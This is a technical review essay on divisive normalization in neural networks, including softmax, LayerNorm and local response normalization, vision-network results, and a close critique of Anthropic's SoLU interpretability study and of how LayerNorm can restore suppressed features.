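Softmax is the normalization equation with each drive set to e^(xᵢ), γ = 1, n = 1 and σ = 0. Its weights sum to 1, so one unit's weight can rise only if another's falls. Multiplying all the inputs by a number c has the same effect as raising the exponent n from 1 to c, so scaling up the inputs strengthens the competition.

| Inputs | Softmax weights |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 |
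| 4, 3, 2 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 8, 6, 4 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 20, 15, 10 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 |

If every input to softmax is multiplied by c, the ratio of a smaller input's weight to the largest input's weight is e^(−cd), where d is the gap between the two original inputs. This ratio shrinks towards zero as c grows, so softmax approaches winner-take-all. Inputs tied for largest have equal weights at any c.

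Image networks used a more direct copy of the neuroscience model. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has layers of local response normalization. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) gives the formula as

bᵢ = aᵢ / (k + α Σⱼ aⱼ²)^β

Here aᵢ is the activation of channel i at one position in the image, after a ReLU, and k, α and β are constants. The sum covers a few neighbouring channels at the same position (five in AlexNet). *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which uses nearly the same formula, describes the effect as "competition for large activations". It also notes that the order of the channels is arbitrary and fixed before training. The designer therefore decides which units compete before they have learned to detect anything.

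Transformers use LayerNorm or RMSNorm, normally on the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation s:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(s² + c)

The constant c only prevents division by zero. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_N²)/N)

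This is the vector divided by its Euclidean length and multiplied by √N. Both operations usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which the next weight matrix can absorb.

*Normalizing the Normalizers* (Ren, Liao and colleagues, 2017) puts layer normalization and batch normalization into one divisive framework. But batch normalization rescales each unit using that unit's own mean and spread over a batch of examples. A strongly active unit therefore doesn't lower the output of its neighbours, so batch normalization isn't competition in the sense used here.

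### Why dividing by length favours no axes

Competition can align features with neurons only if it treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. Dividing by Euclidean length does not. A rotation R leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so

Rx / ‖Rx‖ = R(x / ‖x‖)

For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). The rotation that takes (3, 4) to (5, 0) also takes (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), which is (5, 0) divided by its own length. Rotating before or after dividing therefore gives the same result. With a ReLU, the order matters, as the earlier example with (1, −1) showed.

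The argument also holds with a constant added to the denominator. Sinz and Bethge write their version of divisive normalization as a unit vector times a new length that depends only on the old length. The operation therefore changes the length of each activation vector but not its direction. Suppose one network stores its features along the neuron axes and another stores them at 45° to those axes. If the surrounding weights compensate for the rotation, both networks have the same outputs and loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the readable one.

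Other members of the family do treat the axes differently from other directions. The table below compares three vectors of length 4. The first stores a feature on one neuron, and the other two spread it across four. The entries give each vector's length after each operation, leaving out any constant in the denominator.

| Operation | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
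| Divide by Euclidean length | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RMSNorm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| LayerNorm | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Divide by the sum of absolute values | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square each entry, divide by the sum of squares | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x · softmax(x) | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

LayerNorm erases (2, 2, 2, 2) because subtracting the mean removes the part that all units share. This singles out the direction in which all units rise equally, not the axes of individual units. The vector (2, 2, −2, −2) is spread over the units as evenly as (2, 2, 2, 2), but LayerNorm preserves it as well as it preserves (4, 0, 0, 0).

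An equation like Heeger's, with n = 2, favours the axes only because it squares each unit's response separately. The version Sinz and Bethge analysed leaves the numerator unsquared, so it preserves the signs of the responses and does not favour the axes.

Local response normalization sums squares over a few channels instead of the whole layer, so it can produce a larger output when a feature is spread across channels, which works against interpretability. With k = α = 1 and β = ½, a feature of strength 4 on a single channel becomes 4/√17 = 0.97. If the same feature is spread as four activations of 2 over channels too far apart to share a pool, each becomes 2/√5 = 0.89, and their combined length is 1.8.

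Softmax weighting gives the clearest advantage to a feature on one neuron. For (4, 0, 0, 0), the first softmax weight is 0.95, so the length of x · softmax(x) is 3.8, down from 4. For (2, 2, 2, 2), every weight is a quarter, and the length falls from 4 to 1. The advantage is smaller when the activations are small. If all the inputs are a tenth as large, the two lengths are 0.13 and 0.10. A network could therefore avoid most of the competition by keeping its activations small. A LayerNorm after the softmax weighting could also enlarge the shrunken vector again. Elhage and colleagues tested x · softmax(x), called the softmax linear unit, in language models, with mixed results for interpretability.

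### What divisive normalization did for vision networks

Most researchers who put divisive normalization into deep networks wanted better accuracy or robustness. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) traces division between units back at least to the Neocognitron, an ancestor of today's convolutional networks. *Local Response Normalization*, a set of notes on the AlexNet paper, reports that local response normalization lowered AlexNet's error rate by 1.4 percentage points when the network had one guess at the class and by 1.2 points when it had five. It also lowered a four-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 from 13% to 11%.

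Miller, Chung and Miller (2022), in *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet*, tested a learned version of divisive normalization. They arranged the features along a line, and the influence of one feature on another fell off exponentially with distance. Adding divisive normalization to AlexNet variants with batch normalization, group normalization or no other normalization always improved accuracy on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, generally by one to two points.

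This is one of the few such studies that looked inside the network. The divisive layers made activations sparser, while the standard normalization layers made them less sparse. By the final layer, however, networks with only divisive normalization were less sparse than networks with only standard normalization. Miller and colleagues also measured manifold capacity, which reflects how easily a linear readout can separate the categories. Rotating a layer's activations mixes its units without changing this separability, so the measure cannot show whether individual units are readable. In the first layer, divisive normalization shifted the filters towards finer detail. Miller and colleagues described the filters' frequency content but did not test whether each unit responded to one feature.

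*Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) presented a version of AlexNet that divides a unit's response by the activity around it only where the two are statistically dependent. The method captured spatial dependencies among features, such as those in textures. Like Schwartz and Simoncelli's model, it targets dependence between responses.

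The gains are larger when the test images differ from the training images. Image segmentation assigns every pixel to a class such as road or car. Hernández-Cámara, Laparra and Malo (2022), in *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation*, added divisive layers to a U-Net, a standard segmentation network. They trained it only on street scenes in good weather and tested it on the same kind of scene with simulated fog. The scores are intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover.

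| Weather | No divisive layers | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Light fog | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Medium fog | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Heavy fog | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Four normalization layers helped in every condition, with the relative gain rising from 7% in clear weather to 18% in heavy fog. They increased the parameter count by only 1.8%. A single layer, applied directly to the colour channels, helped only in heavy fog. A follow-up paper, *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?* (Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2024), tested the four-layer design on night scenes, video-game images and photographs with altered brightness and contrast. The design outperformed the ordinary U-Net on all of them, with the largest gains at low brightness and low contrast.

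The 2022 paper presents this as an "explainable" way to make networks adapt, which is true in the sense that we know what the layer computes. It also plots two channels, one for vertical and one for horizontal edges, and shows that the divisive layer recovers distant details that fog had hidden. This explains the layer's effect on the activations, but it doesn't show that most channels have one meaning, since a channel that responds to both cars and trees could be just as stable in fog.

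These networks divide by a weighted sum of absolute activations. With equal weights, that rule shrinks features spread across many units more than concentrated ones, as the table of operations shows, so it could have pushed features towards individual units. Not checking the trained networks for this was a missed opportunity.

The same is true of Cekic and colleagues' sparse image classifier. Its divisive step uses the average activation at each image position, mixed with a small share of the highest average in the image. The average is 1 for (4, 0, 0, 0) and 2 for (2, 2, 2, 2), so the spread-out vector is divided by a larger number. The network also has a special training objective and a threshold, so they isolated the effect of division by replacing only that step with batch normalization. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points to 90.4% on clean images but fell by 17.3 points to 46.7% on noisy ones.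 Division thus accounts for a good part of the robustness and more than half of the 5.2-point loss in accuracy on clean images.

Other researchers compared their networks with the primary visual cortex. Cirincione and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, built a network that kept 99% of the standard network's accuracy on clean images and improved robustness by a relative 18%. Its units matched the cortex better on some response properties but not all. Veerabadran and colleagues (2021), in *Bio-Inspired Learnable Divisive Normalization for ANNs*, reproduced properties of neurons in the cortex, and their layer also helped a VGG-9 network learn from fewer examples and reach higher accuracy. A close match to a biological neuron is weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning, because biological neurons can also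 respond to several things.

### Inhibitory circuits

Recent work on inhibitory circuits suggests that normalization may improve accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the activations. Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, trained networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units to classify images of clothing that varied randomly in brightness. Built-in layer normalization raised accuracy, especially when brightness varied widely. They then replaced it by training the inhibitory units to push excitatory activity towards a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The inhibitory units learned to do this, but most of the accuracy gain disappeared.

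The activations in the two kinds of network were similar, but the weight updates were not. Backpropagation through layer normalization changes the error signal δᵢ that reaches each unit to

δ̂ᵢ = (1/√(s² + c)) · (δᵢ − mean(δ) − x̂ᵢ · mean(δx̂))

where x̂ is the normalized activation. The factor in front rescales the errors, the first subtraction removes their average, and the second removes the part that lines up with the activations. When Eyono and colleagues applied this formula to the error signals of the network with learned inhibition, it matched the accuracy of built-in layer normalization. Removing the average was enough by itself at both brightness ranges they tested for this (none and the widest). With errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, this step leaves 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so an error shared by every unit no longer moves all their weights together.

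In these networks, normalizing the activity did little unless the learning signals were also normalized, so higher accuracy does not show that normalization gave the units better features.

Some of this work cites interpretability as a motivation, but means understanding a network's dynamics rather than what its units represent. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, criticise ordinary recurrent networks for lacking interpretability. Their circuit settles to the normalization equation, and they prove that a basic version of it is stable whatever its parameters. It performs about as well as LSTMs, a standard type of recurrent network, on sequence tasks. They also derive an energy function that the circuit minimises, which makes its dynamics easier to understand, but they did not examine which features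 a trained unit represents.

Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, examined what individual units respond to. Their model neurons have branches that combine excitation E and inhibition I either by subtraction, E − I, or by division, E/(1 + E + I) in an outermost branch. With E = 3, raising I from 0 to 4 lowers the subtractive result from 3 to −1 and the divisive result from 0.75 to 0.375. Deeper neurons that used division kept their accuracy better on noisy images, but subtraction coped better when the brightness of the whole image changed a lot. The second finding is a little surprising, because gain control is one of the main reasons for proposing division.

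In one experiment, ten such neurons classified handwritten digits. The experimenters assigned one digit to each neuron before training, and in the divisive network shown, each neuron responded most strongly on average to its own digit. Excitatory connections tended to sample pixels that were active for that digit, while inhibitory ones sampled fewer of them. The subtractive network learned the same organisation, so division wasn't necessary to produce it. In both networks, the inhibition came from the image rather than from the other neurons.

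## Softmax linear units in language models

In June 2022, the AI company Anthropic published the first large test of whether competition makes a language model's neurons interpretable. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, using the softmax linear unit (SoLU) as the activation function. They measured how well the models predicted text and how many of their neurons a person could interpret at a glance.

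### From a sigmoid to a softmax

The baseline models used GELU, which is approximately

GELU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x), where sigmoid(z) = e^z / (e^z + 1)

The sigmoid acts as a gate on the neuron's input. Its value depends only on that input, and it ranges from near 0 when the input is large and negative to near 1 when it is large and positive. It is also the simplest case of a softmax, because sigmoid(z) is the weight that softmax gives to z when the only other input is fixed at 0. SoLU, defined as x · softmax(x), replaces that fixed 0 with the inputs of all the other neurons in the layer.

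For the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), GELU gives about (4.0, 0.8, 4.0, 0.8) and SoLU gives (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). If the other three inputs were 0, the second neuron's GELU output would still be 0.8, but its SoLU output would rise to 0.48.

Elhage and colleagues chose SoLU because it combines three properties they thought might discourage polysemantic neurons. Strong neurons suppress weak ones (lateral inhibition), most outputs are close to zero (approximate sparsity), and a neuron's output grows faster than its input (superlinearity). All three penalise spreading a feature across neurons, so the researchers expected training to align features with neurons.

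Competition is stronger in a real layer than in these four-neuron examples. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons and all but one have an input of 0. If the remaining neuron has an input of 4, it outputs 0.07. If its input is 8, it outputs 3.9, so doubling the input multiplies the output by 56.

In the larger models, each neuron competed with only some of the others in its layer, because Anthropic divided the layer's activations among several processors and ran the softmax separately on each part. In informal experiments, Elhage and colleagues saw no substantial effect on performance or interpretability from this division.

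### Performance with and without LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The performance loss was greater in larger models.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, since a network with less overlap between features can represent fewer of them. But poor scaling could also cause the loss. SoLU's outputs are tiny unless the inputs are large, as the 3,072-neuron example shows, and badly scaled activations can make a network hard to train.

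The researchers therefore added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, hoping to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. This removed the performance penalty, but they later suspected that it did so partly by letting suppressed features back through. They interpreted the activations from before the extra LayerNorm.

*Softmax Linear Units* converts differences in loss into differences in model size to compare models of different sizes. For example, a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters that reached the loss expected of a 2-billion-parameter baseline would have a multiplier of 2. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the multiplier for SoLU with LayerNorm stayed between 0.95 and 1.05, and it was 1.01 for the largest model. In most cases the loss was within about 0.01 of the baseline's, with total losses between 1.6 and 3. A difference of 0.01 changes the typical probability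 given to the correct token by about 1%.

Results on seven standard benchmarks were also similar overall. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Training was less than 1% slower. Elhage and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for SoLU, so it may perform slightly better with tuning.

However, the baseline models didn't have the extra LayerNorm. If the extra LayerNorm also improves a GELU model, it could be hiding a remaining performance loss from the softmax. The results show that SoLU and LayerNorm together are competitive with a standard transformer, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to use them, but they don't show that competition between neurons doesn't hurt performance.

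### The blinded neuron study

For the main test of interpretability, Elhage and colleagues used models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size they sampled 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline. They sampled another 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, for a total of 660.

Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, the rater saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Red shading showed how strongly it fired on each token. The rater had one to two minutes to look for a pattern, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The instructions gave the word "apple" and phrases relating to music as examples.

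| Model size | Baseline | LayerNorm without SoLU | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% interpretable | about halfway between the other two (16 layers only) | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | – | 42% |

In models of up to 40 layers, the gain is too large and consistent to be due to chance in which neurons were sampled. Pooling the four model sizes gives 240 neurons of each kind, and the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 16 to 34 percentage points.

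The result of the LayerNorm control is much less certain because it comes from 60 neurons. With that sample, the 95% interval around a rate halfway between 35% and 60% covers nearly that whole range, so LayerNorm might account for almost none of the gain or almost all of it. A large effect would be surprising, since LayerNorm by itself does not directly favor features that align with neurons. The blinded study also did not test SoLU without LayerNorm, so the claim that SoLU alone makes neurons more interpretable relies on the preliminary experiments.

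### What the raters could and could not see

The blinding prevented the raters from deliberately favouring their own method, but the two kinds of neuron could still look different. Suppose a neuron has an input of 4 on its main feature and 2 on something unrelated. With GELU, the unrelated activation is 48% as strong as the main one. With SoLU, in the layer of 3,072 neurons with all the others at 0, it is 7% as strong. The neuron responds to the same two things either way, but with SoLU the shading on the unrelated text would be much fainter. Part of the improvement could therefore come from weak responses being harder to see. A rater might also have learned to recognise SoLU neurons by their cleaner shading.

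One of the three raters found about 20% of baseline neurons interpretable and the other two found about 40%, while all three found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. After the unblinding, the first rater turned out to be less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues say the true effect may be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, though they are wary of concluding much from this. But SoLU shrinks small activations by design, so a rater who objects to them will favour SoLU neurons whether or not those neurons have fewer meanings.

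The snippets also contained few counterexamples. If a neuron fired on only some phrases about music, a rater would usually see just those phrases and might conclude that it detected music in general. Conversely, some neurons might have had a clear meaning that nobody could find in two minutes.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits in the paper, and later added a note with a stronger caveat. They had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning when it fires strongly would usually have a single meaning overall, but further experiments made them less optimistic, especially when researchers try to make the strong activations monosemantic. They now describe the measure as "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" that aim for monosemantic models. SoLU is such an experiment, so the note undermines the headline result. The study still shows that SoLU makes strong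 activations easier to describe, but it does not show that SoLU neurons have fewer meanings.

The evidence is better for a few individual neurons. In a one-layer model, an MLP neuron affects the output directly, so multiplying its output weights by the matrix that produces the token scores shows which tokens it makes more likely (leaving LayerNorm aside). One neuron appeared to fire on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words, as expected of a base64 detector. This check doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the snippets that activate the neuron most, but it can't rule out weak responses to other text.

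Elhage and colleagues also explored the larger models informally. They found three early neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer fired on a number only when it was a count of people. In the last layer, another fired on the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to follow, which helps the model spell out "stragglers". They had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of ordinary models, so SoLU clearly helped them. But they didn't search ordinary models in the same way, so these examples don't show how much of the difference was due to SoLU.

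### The drop at 64 layers

At 64 layers the gain fell to nine points. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may have neurons for more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognise in one or two minutes. They also had the impression that the largest model's concepts were more sophisticated. But the baseline's score stayed at about a third. If concepts become harder to recognise as models grow, that score should have fallen too, unless the baseline's interpretable neurons mostly represented simple concepts.

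Neurons in larger models also aren't always harder to describe. Elhage and colleagues saw cases where one neuron in a small model seemed to split into several in a larger one, such as a neuron for hexadecimal numbers splitting into neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. A neuron for the character "3" in hexadecimal is more specific than the original but just as easy to describe.

They also suggest that something about deep models or their training weakens SoLU's effect. One possible reason is that larger models may depend more on whatever SoLU suppresses, since SoLU without LayerNorm reduced their performance more. Larger models would therefore benefit more from getting around the competition through the LayerNorm. But then the interpretability gain should decline gradually with size, and the reported gain was still strong at 40 layers (12 billion parameters).

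Chance might also partly explain what Elhage and colleagues call a "sharp transition". With 60 neurons from each model, 33% and 42% correspond to about 20 and 25 neurons. The 95% interval for the gain at 64 layers runs from roughly −8 to 26 points, so it includes both no effect and the 25-point gain of the smaller models. Rating more neurons would test this explanation, and giving raters more time would test whether the concepts are just harder to recognise. Until someone does both, the study gives little information about whether SoLU helps in models larger than 12 billion parameters.

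### Later use and re-examination

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, later trained and released small models with SoLU and GELU. In *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* (2023), a list of open problems, he called the paper's measures of polysemanticity "somewhat limited". He invited other researchers to repeat the rating test on the released models, find better measures and test whether LayerNorm lets suppressed features through. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues worked on the LayerNorm question in a hackathon and reported their results in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023). They found no compelling evidence that LayerNorm lets suppressed features through, but left the question open.

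Other researchers used SoLU models because they considered the neurons more interpretable. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built a tool that turns a neuron's behaviour into a graph of the tokens that activate it and the context those tokens need. One graph shows a neuron that fires on "except" after certain other words. The researchers called a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer an "ideal test-bed" because, they said, SoLU models have more neurons that each represent a single feature.

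Their experiments don't test that assumption, because they had no GELU model for comparison. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages that activated it most, built the graph from half of them and tested it on the other half. They counted the neuron as firing only when its activation was more than half of its maximum. The test therefore measures how well the graph predicts strong activations in passages chosen for having them. Like the original ratings, it leaves out passages that activate the neuron only weakly.

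Some separate evidence suggests that the activation function affects how easy neurons are to explain. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations, reported that training models with different activation functions improved the scores. This supports the idea of designing models to be interpretable, but an explanation can score highly and still miss a neuron's other meanings.

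In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for a cost that ordinary performance tests might miss. They used model stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another with a trained linear map, keeping all the original weights fixed. If the combined model predicts text well, the early layers must supply information that the later layers can use.

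Brown and colleagues stitched together Nanda's three- and four-layer SoLU and GELU models, which have 9.4 million and 13 million parameters. At every layer they tested, feeding SoLU representations into a GELU model raised the loss more than the reverse. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so GELU representations may contain more useful information.

In the paper's control experiment, joining a SoLU model to itself also worked better than joining a GELU model to itself. In both comparisons, the better combination had later layers from a SoLU model. Another possible explanation is therefore that SoLU's later layers work better across an imperfect connection, whatever information the early layers supply. Mixed pairs did worse than either model joined to itself, so the two kinds of model seem to represent information differently, but this doesn't show which representation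 contains more information. The models tested are also thousands of times smaller than Anthropic's largest.

By October 2023 Anthropic had turned to sparse autoencoders, after Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models. Korznikov and colleagues, who returned to the architectural approach in 2026, argue that SoLU's soft competition does not guarantee monosemantic neurons, because lower activations can mask a neuron's other meanings without removing them. Their model instead sets all but a fixed number of neurons to exactly zero.

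Barez and colleagues instead take SoLU's limits as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero. They present SoLU as an early design that made neurons more monosemantic but was limited by the LayerNorm, and suggest that constraining one layer's activations may not remove the network's incentive for superposition. They describe SoLU's benefit more confidently than the 2022 study supports, because its raters judged only strong activations and its authors no longer trust those judgements as a measure of monosemanticity.

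## Where suppressed features go

When competition shrinks a feature that many neurons share, the network can either stop using the feature or keep using the smaller version. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that their models kept using such features, because the LayerNorm they placed after SoLU can scale the features back up.

### What LayerNorm undoes

If we multiply every entry of a vector by the same positive number α, its standard deviation and each entry's distance from the mean also grow by a factor of α. LayerNorm divides these distances by the standard deviation, so α cancels:

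LN(αx) = LN(x)

SoLU divides every neuron's output by the same number, Z = Σⱼ e^(xⱼ). Setting α to 1/Z gives

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

where exp(x) applies the exponential to each entry separately. The softmax denominator is the part of SoLU through which neurons suppress one another, and it has no effect on anything the model computes after the LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues note that one could train a model with x · exp(x) and switch to SoLU afterwards, apart from numerical differences. The cancellation also holds in their largest models, which split the softmax and the LayerNorm into the same blocks of neurons.

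The denominator does change the activations the human raters saw, because those were taken before the LayerNorm. The raters therefore saw stronger competition than the kind that affects the model's output.

Some competition remains after the cancellation. A strongly active neuron raises the layer's standard deviation, so LayerNorm shrinks the other neurons' contributions. The exponential also widens the gaps between neurons, turning inputs of 4 and 1 into 218 and 2.7.

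The table shows SoLU followed by a LayerNorm without its learned gain and bias. The first input has a feature on one neuron, the second has a feature spread over two, and the third has both features.

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.52 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |
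| (1, 1, 4, 0) | (0.04, 0.04, 3.58, 0) | 3.6 | (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60) | 2 |

SoLU makes the spread-out feature about seven times shorter than the concentrated one. LayerNorm makes their lengths equal again, because it turns any four numbers that are not all the same into a vector of length 2, the square root of 4.

LayerNorm preserves the contrast between units within one vector. In the third row, the strong neuron is about 80 times further above the inactive neuron than the two weak ones are, both before and after LayerNorm. In the input, it was only four times further above.

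The cancellation is inexact because LayerNorm adds a constant c, often 0.00001, to the variance. In a layer of 3,072 neurons whose inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the variance of SoLU's output would be only about 0.0000013, and LayerNorm would scale the vector to only roughly a third of its usual length. The network can avoid this by learning larger inputs.

### The "left/right" neuron

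To see whether real neurons behave this way, Elhage and colleagues collected passages that activated a neuron at many strengths. They compared the passages at each strength before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more passages were unrelated to the neuron's apparent feature after the LayerNorm than before it, especially where the activation was weak.

One of the researchers then checked a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe body parts. He took about a thousand passages from the neuron's activations before and after the LayerNorm and sorted them by whether they fitted that description. Unrelated passages were much more common among the weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it.

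LayerNorm can produce this result without making the neuron respond to anything new. Suppose the neuron outputs 0.5 on "left arm", in a layer whose activations have a standard deviation of 0.05. On an unrelated passage it outputs only 0.01, but activations across the layer are also small, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Before LayerNorm, the second activation is 2% of the first. Afterwards, both are about 10, ignoring the subtraction of the mean.

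The check was informal, covered one neuron and was not blinded, but Elhage and colleagues found the effect so striking that they believe it is real. We would expect some effect of this kind from the arithmetic alone. Neither the arithmetic nor the check shows whether later layers use the enlarged activations, and the hackathon project also left this question open.

Elhage and colleagues take the recovery in performance with the extra LayerNorm as circumstantial evidence for superposition, but better-scaled activations could also explain it.

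Replacing the extra LayerNorm with a fixed multiplier for each layer would help distinguish between these explanations, because a fixed multiplier can correct the average scale but cannot enlarge small vectors more than large ones. A return of the performance penalty would suggest hidden features, while the original problem was probably scale if the penalty didn't return.

### Two tiers of features

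Elhage and colleagues propose that a SoLU layer contains something like two tiers of features. First-tier features align with single neurons and dominate the layer whenever they are present. Second-tier features are spread over several neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active.

The table above shows how this could work. LayerNorm puts the spread-out feature's two neurons 2 units above the inactive ones when the feature occurs alone, but only 0.03 units above them when a strong neuron is also active. The next layer receives the feature at nearly 70 times the strength in the first case, although the feature's own input is the same in both cases.

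The hypothesis depends on how often a layer has no active first-tier features. If at least one is active on almost every token, the second tier can rarely have much effect. One could measure the share of tokens on which every SoLU activation is small, then check whether removing the activations on those tokens makes predictions worse.

If the hypothesis is right, SoLU makes part of the layer easier to read and the rest harder. Elhage and colleagues suspect that many second-tier features are essential to the model's performance and harder to study than the features of an ordinary model. They warn that someone who looked only at SoLU activations could mistakenly think they understood all the features. For example, an auditor who found no neuron for some topic might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it. In an ordinary model, polysemantic neurons at least make it obvious that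 something remains unexplained.

How researchers choose designs could make this worse. If they select for readability and performance but test readability only on strong activations, they will tend to keep designs that hide features in weak ones. Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more features than before.

### Weak winners and later amplification

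With SoLU, later rescaling can recover the differences between suppressed neurons. An exact k-winners rule prevents this by setting the losing neurons to zero, but the winning neurons can still be only weakly active.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders with TopK activations, where many of the units that count as active may have tiny values. It suggests counting the units needed to reach 75% or 95% of the total activation. Suppose eight winners have activations of 8, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which sum to 10. The ordinary count is eight, but the strongest unit provides 80% of the total and the strongest three provide 95%. This measure helps find weak winners, but it doesn't show whether the network needs them.

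Korznikov and colleagues published activation charts for 20 neurons of their k-winners language model, with examples at peak activation, about half the peak and about a tenth of it. Some neurons keep their meaning at all three levels. A neuron for positive adjectives fires most on "good" and "great", and its weakest examples include "fun", "Sure" and "great".

Another neuron fires most on a colon or dash before a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". It also fires weakly on the "It" in a sentence about regretting a thrown telephone, which is hard to connect with a surprise. Such cases count little toward the model's AutoInterp score, because Korznikov and colleagues sampled the test's active examples in proportion to activation strength.

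These weak activations might carry hidden information or be filler. The rule allows up to eight neurons through on every token, even if only three are relevant. One could test this by zeroing every activation below a tenth of its neuron's peak and measuring the rise in loss, then removing the same total amount of activation from the strong neurons as a control. If removing the weak activations hardly changes the loss, they are mostly filler. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their models, so the test would not require training new ones.

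There is at least one good example of a later layer amplifying an earlier signal. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code, forcing most of the weights to zero and applying a mild k-winners rule to the activations. In one model, a coordinate of the residual stream stores how deeply the current position is nested inside lists. Attention layer 2 writes this value, and layer 3 writes a closely correlated value to the same coordinate.

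Setting layer 3's contribution to zero raised the loss by 0.004. Replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007, so layer 3 was mostly amplifying a signal from layer 2. Gao and colleagues then left layer 3 out of their circuit and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. They warn that rescaling units too freely can hide superposition, because the simplified circuit may no longer show what the extra units were doing.

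Researchers can also test for amplification by freezing the scale of the normalization layers, so that a small vector stays small. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) did this in vision transformers and found that small circuits relied on LayerNorm to make up for missing units.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) permanently removed the rescaling from a language model about the size of GPT-2. The model uses sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can give exactly zero weight. Over 3,400 training steps, all 25 normalization layers were replaced by maps with a fixed standard deviation, and training continued for another 1,600 steps. The final loss was 3.2056, only 0.0087 higher than before.

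So a fairly capable language model can work without input-dependent rescaling. But the original model may still have used it, since the other weights could have adapted during the extra training. To find out what is hidden in a trained SoLU model, one should freeze the scale without retraining. Retraining afterwards would show whether the model can work without the hidden route.

### Parts of the network without competition

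Competition in an MLP layer limits what that layer adds to the residual stream, but it doesn't remove what is already there. The residual stream is h before the layer and h + MLP(h) after it, so a feature in h that loses the competition can still pass through unchanged for later layers to use.

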